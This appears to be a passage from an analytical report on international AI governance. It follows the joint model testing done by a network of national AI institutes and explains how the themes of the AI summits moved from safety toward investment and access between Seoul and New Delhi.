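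The first joint test examined one of Meta's Llama models for general knowledge, performance in several languages, and invented facts in its summaries. It did not cover weapons, perhaps because governments are reluctant to share secret test questions. A later exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses. These choices suggest that countries with different priorities can cooperate most easily on methods they can all use.

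In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names that year. The new name describes the joint tests fairly well, and unlike "safety" or "security" it doesn't commit the members to a view of which risks matter most.

The summits after Bletchley changed more than the network did. The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. Sixteen companies also promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their most capable models. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, a change of name that Araujo and colleagues linked to the French government's emphasis on innovation. The programme covered public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and international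 governance. The largest announcements were about investment. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the final declaration.

India named its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Officials organised it around seven themes, one of which was "safe and trusted AI". The others included skills, social inclusion, science, access to computing power and economic development.

Safety thus went from one of three themes in Seoul to one of five in Paris, if trust counts as safety, and one of seven in New Delhi. As with staff, a smaller share doesn't show that safety got less attention, because the later summits were much bigger. New Delhi was a public event that lasted most of a week. But heads of government have time for only a few sessions, however large the summit is.

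Investment and access to AI gained more places on the programme than present harms did, although the addition of work and inclusion partly answered the critics of Bletchley. Investment and access mattered to most of the countries that had not been invited in 2023. Each host also chose the programme with its own interests in mind, so the change from Seoul to New Delhi may have more to do with which country was hosting than with any shift in how governments generally ranked the risks.
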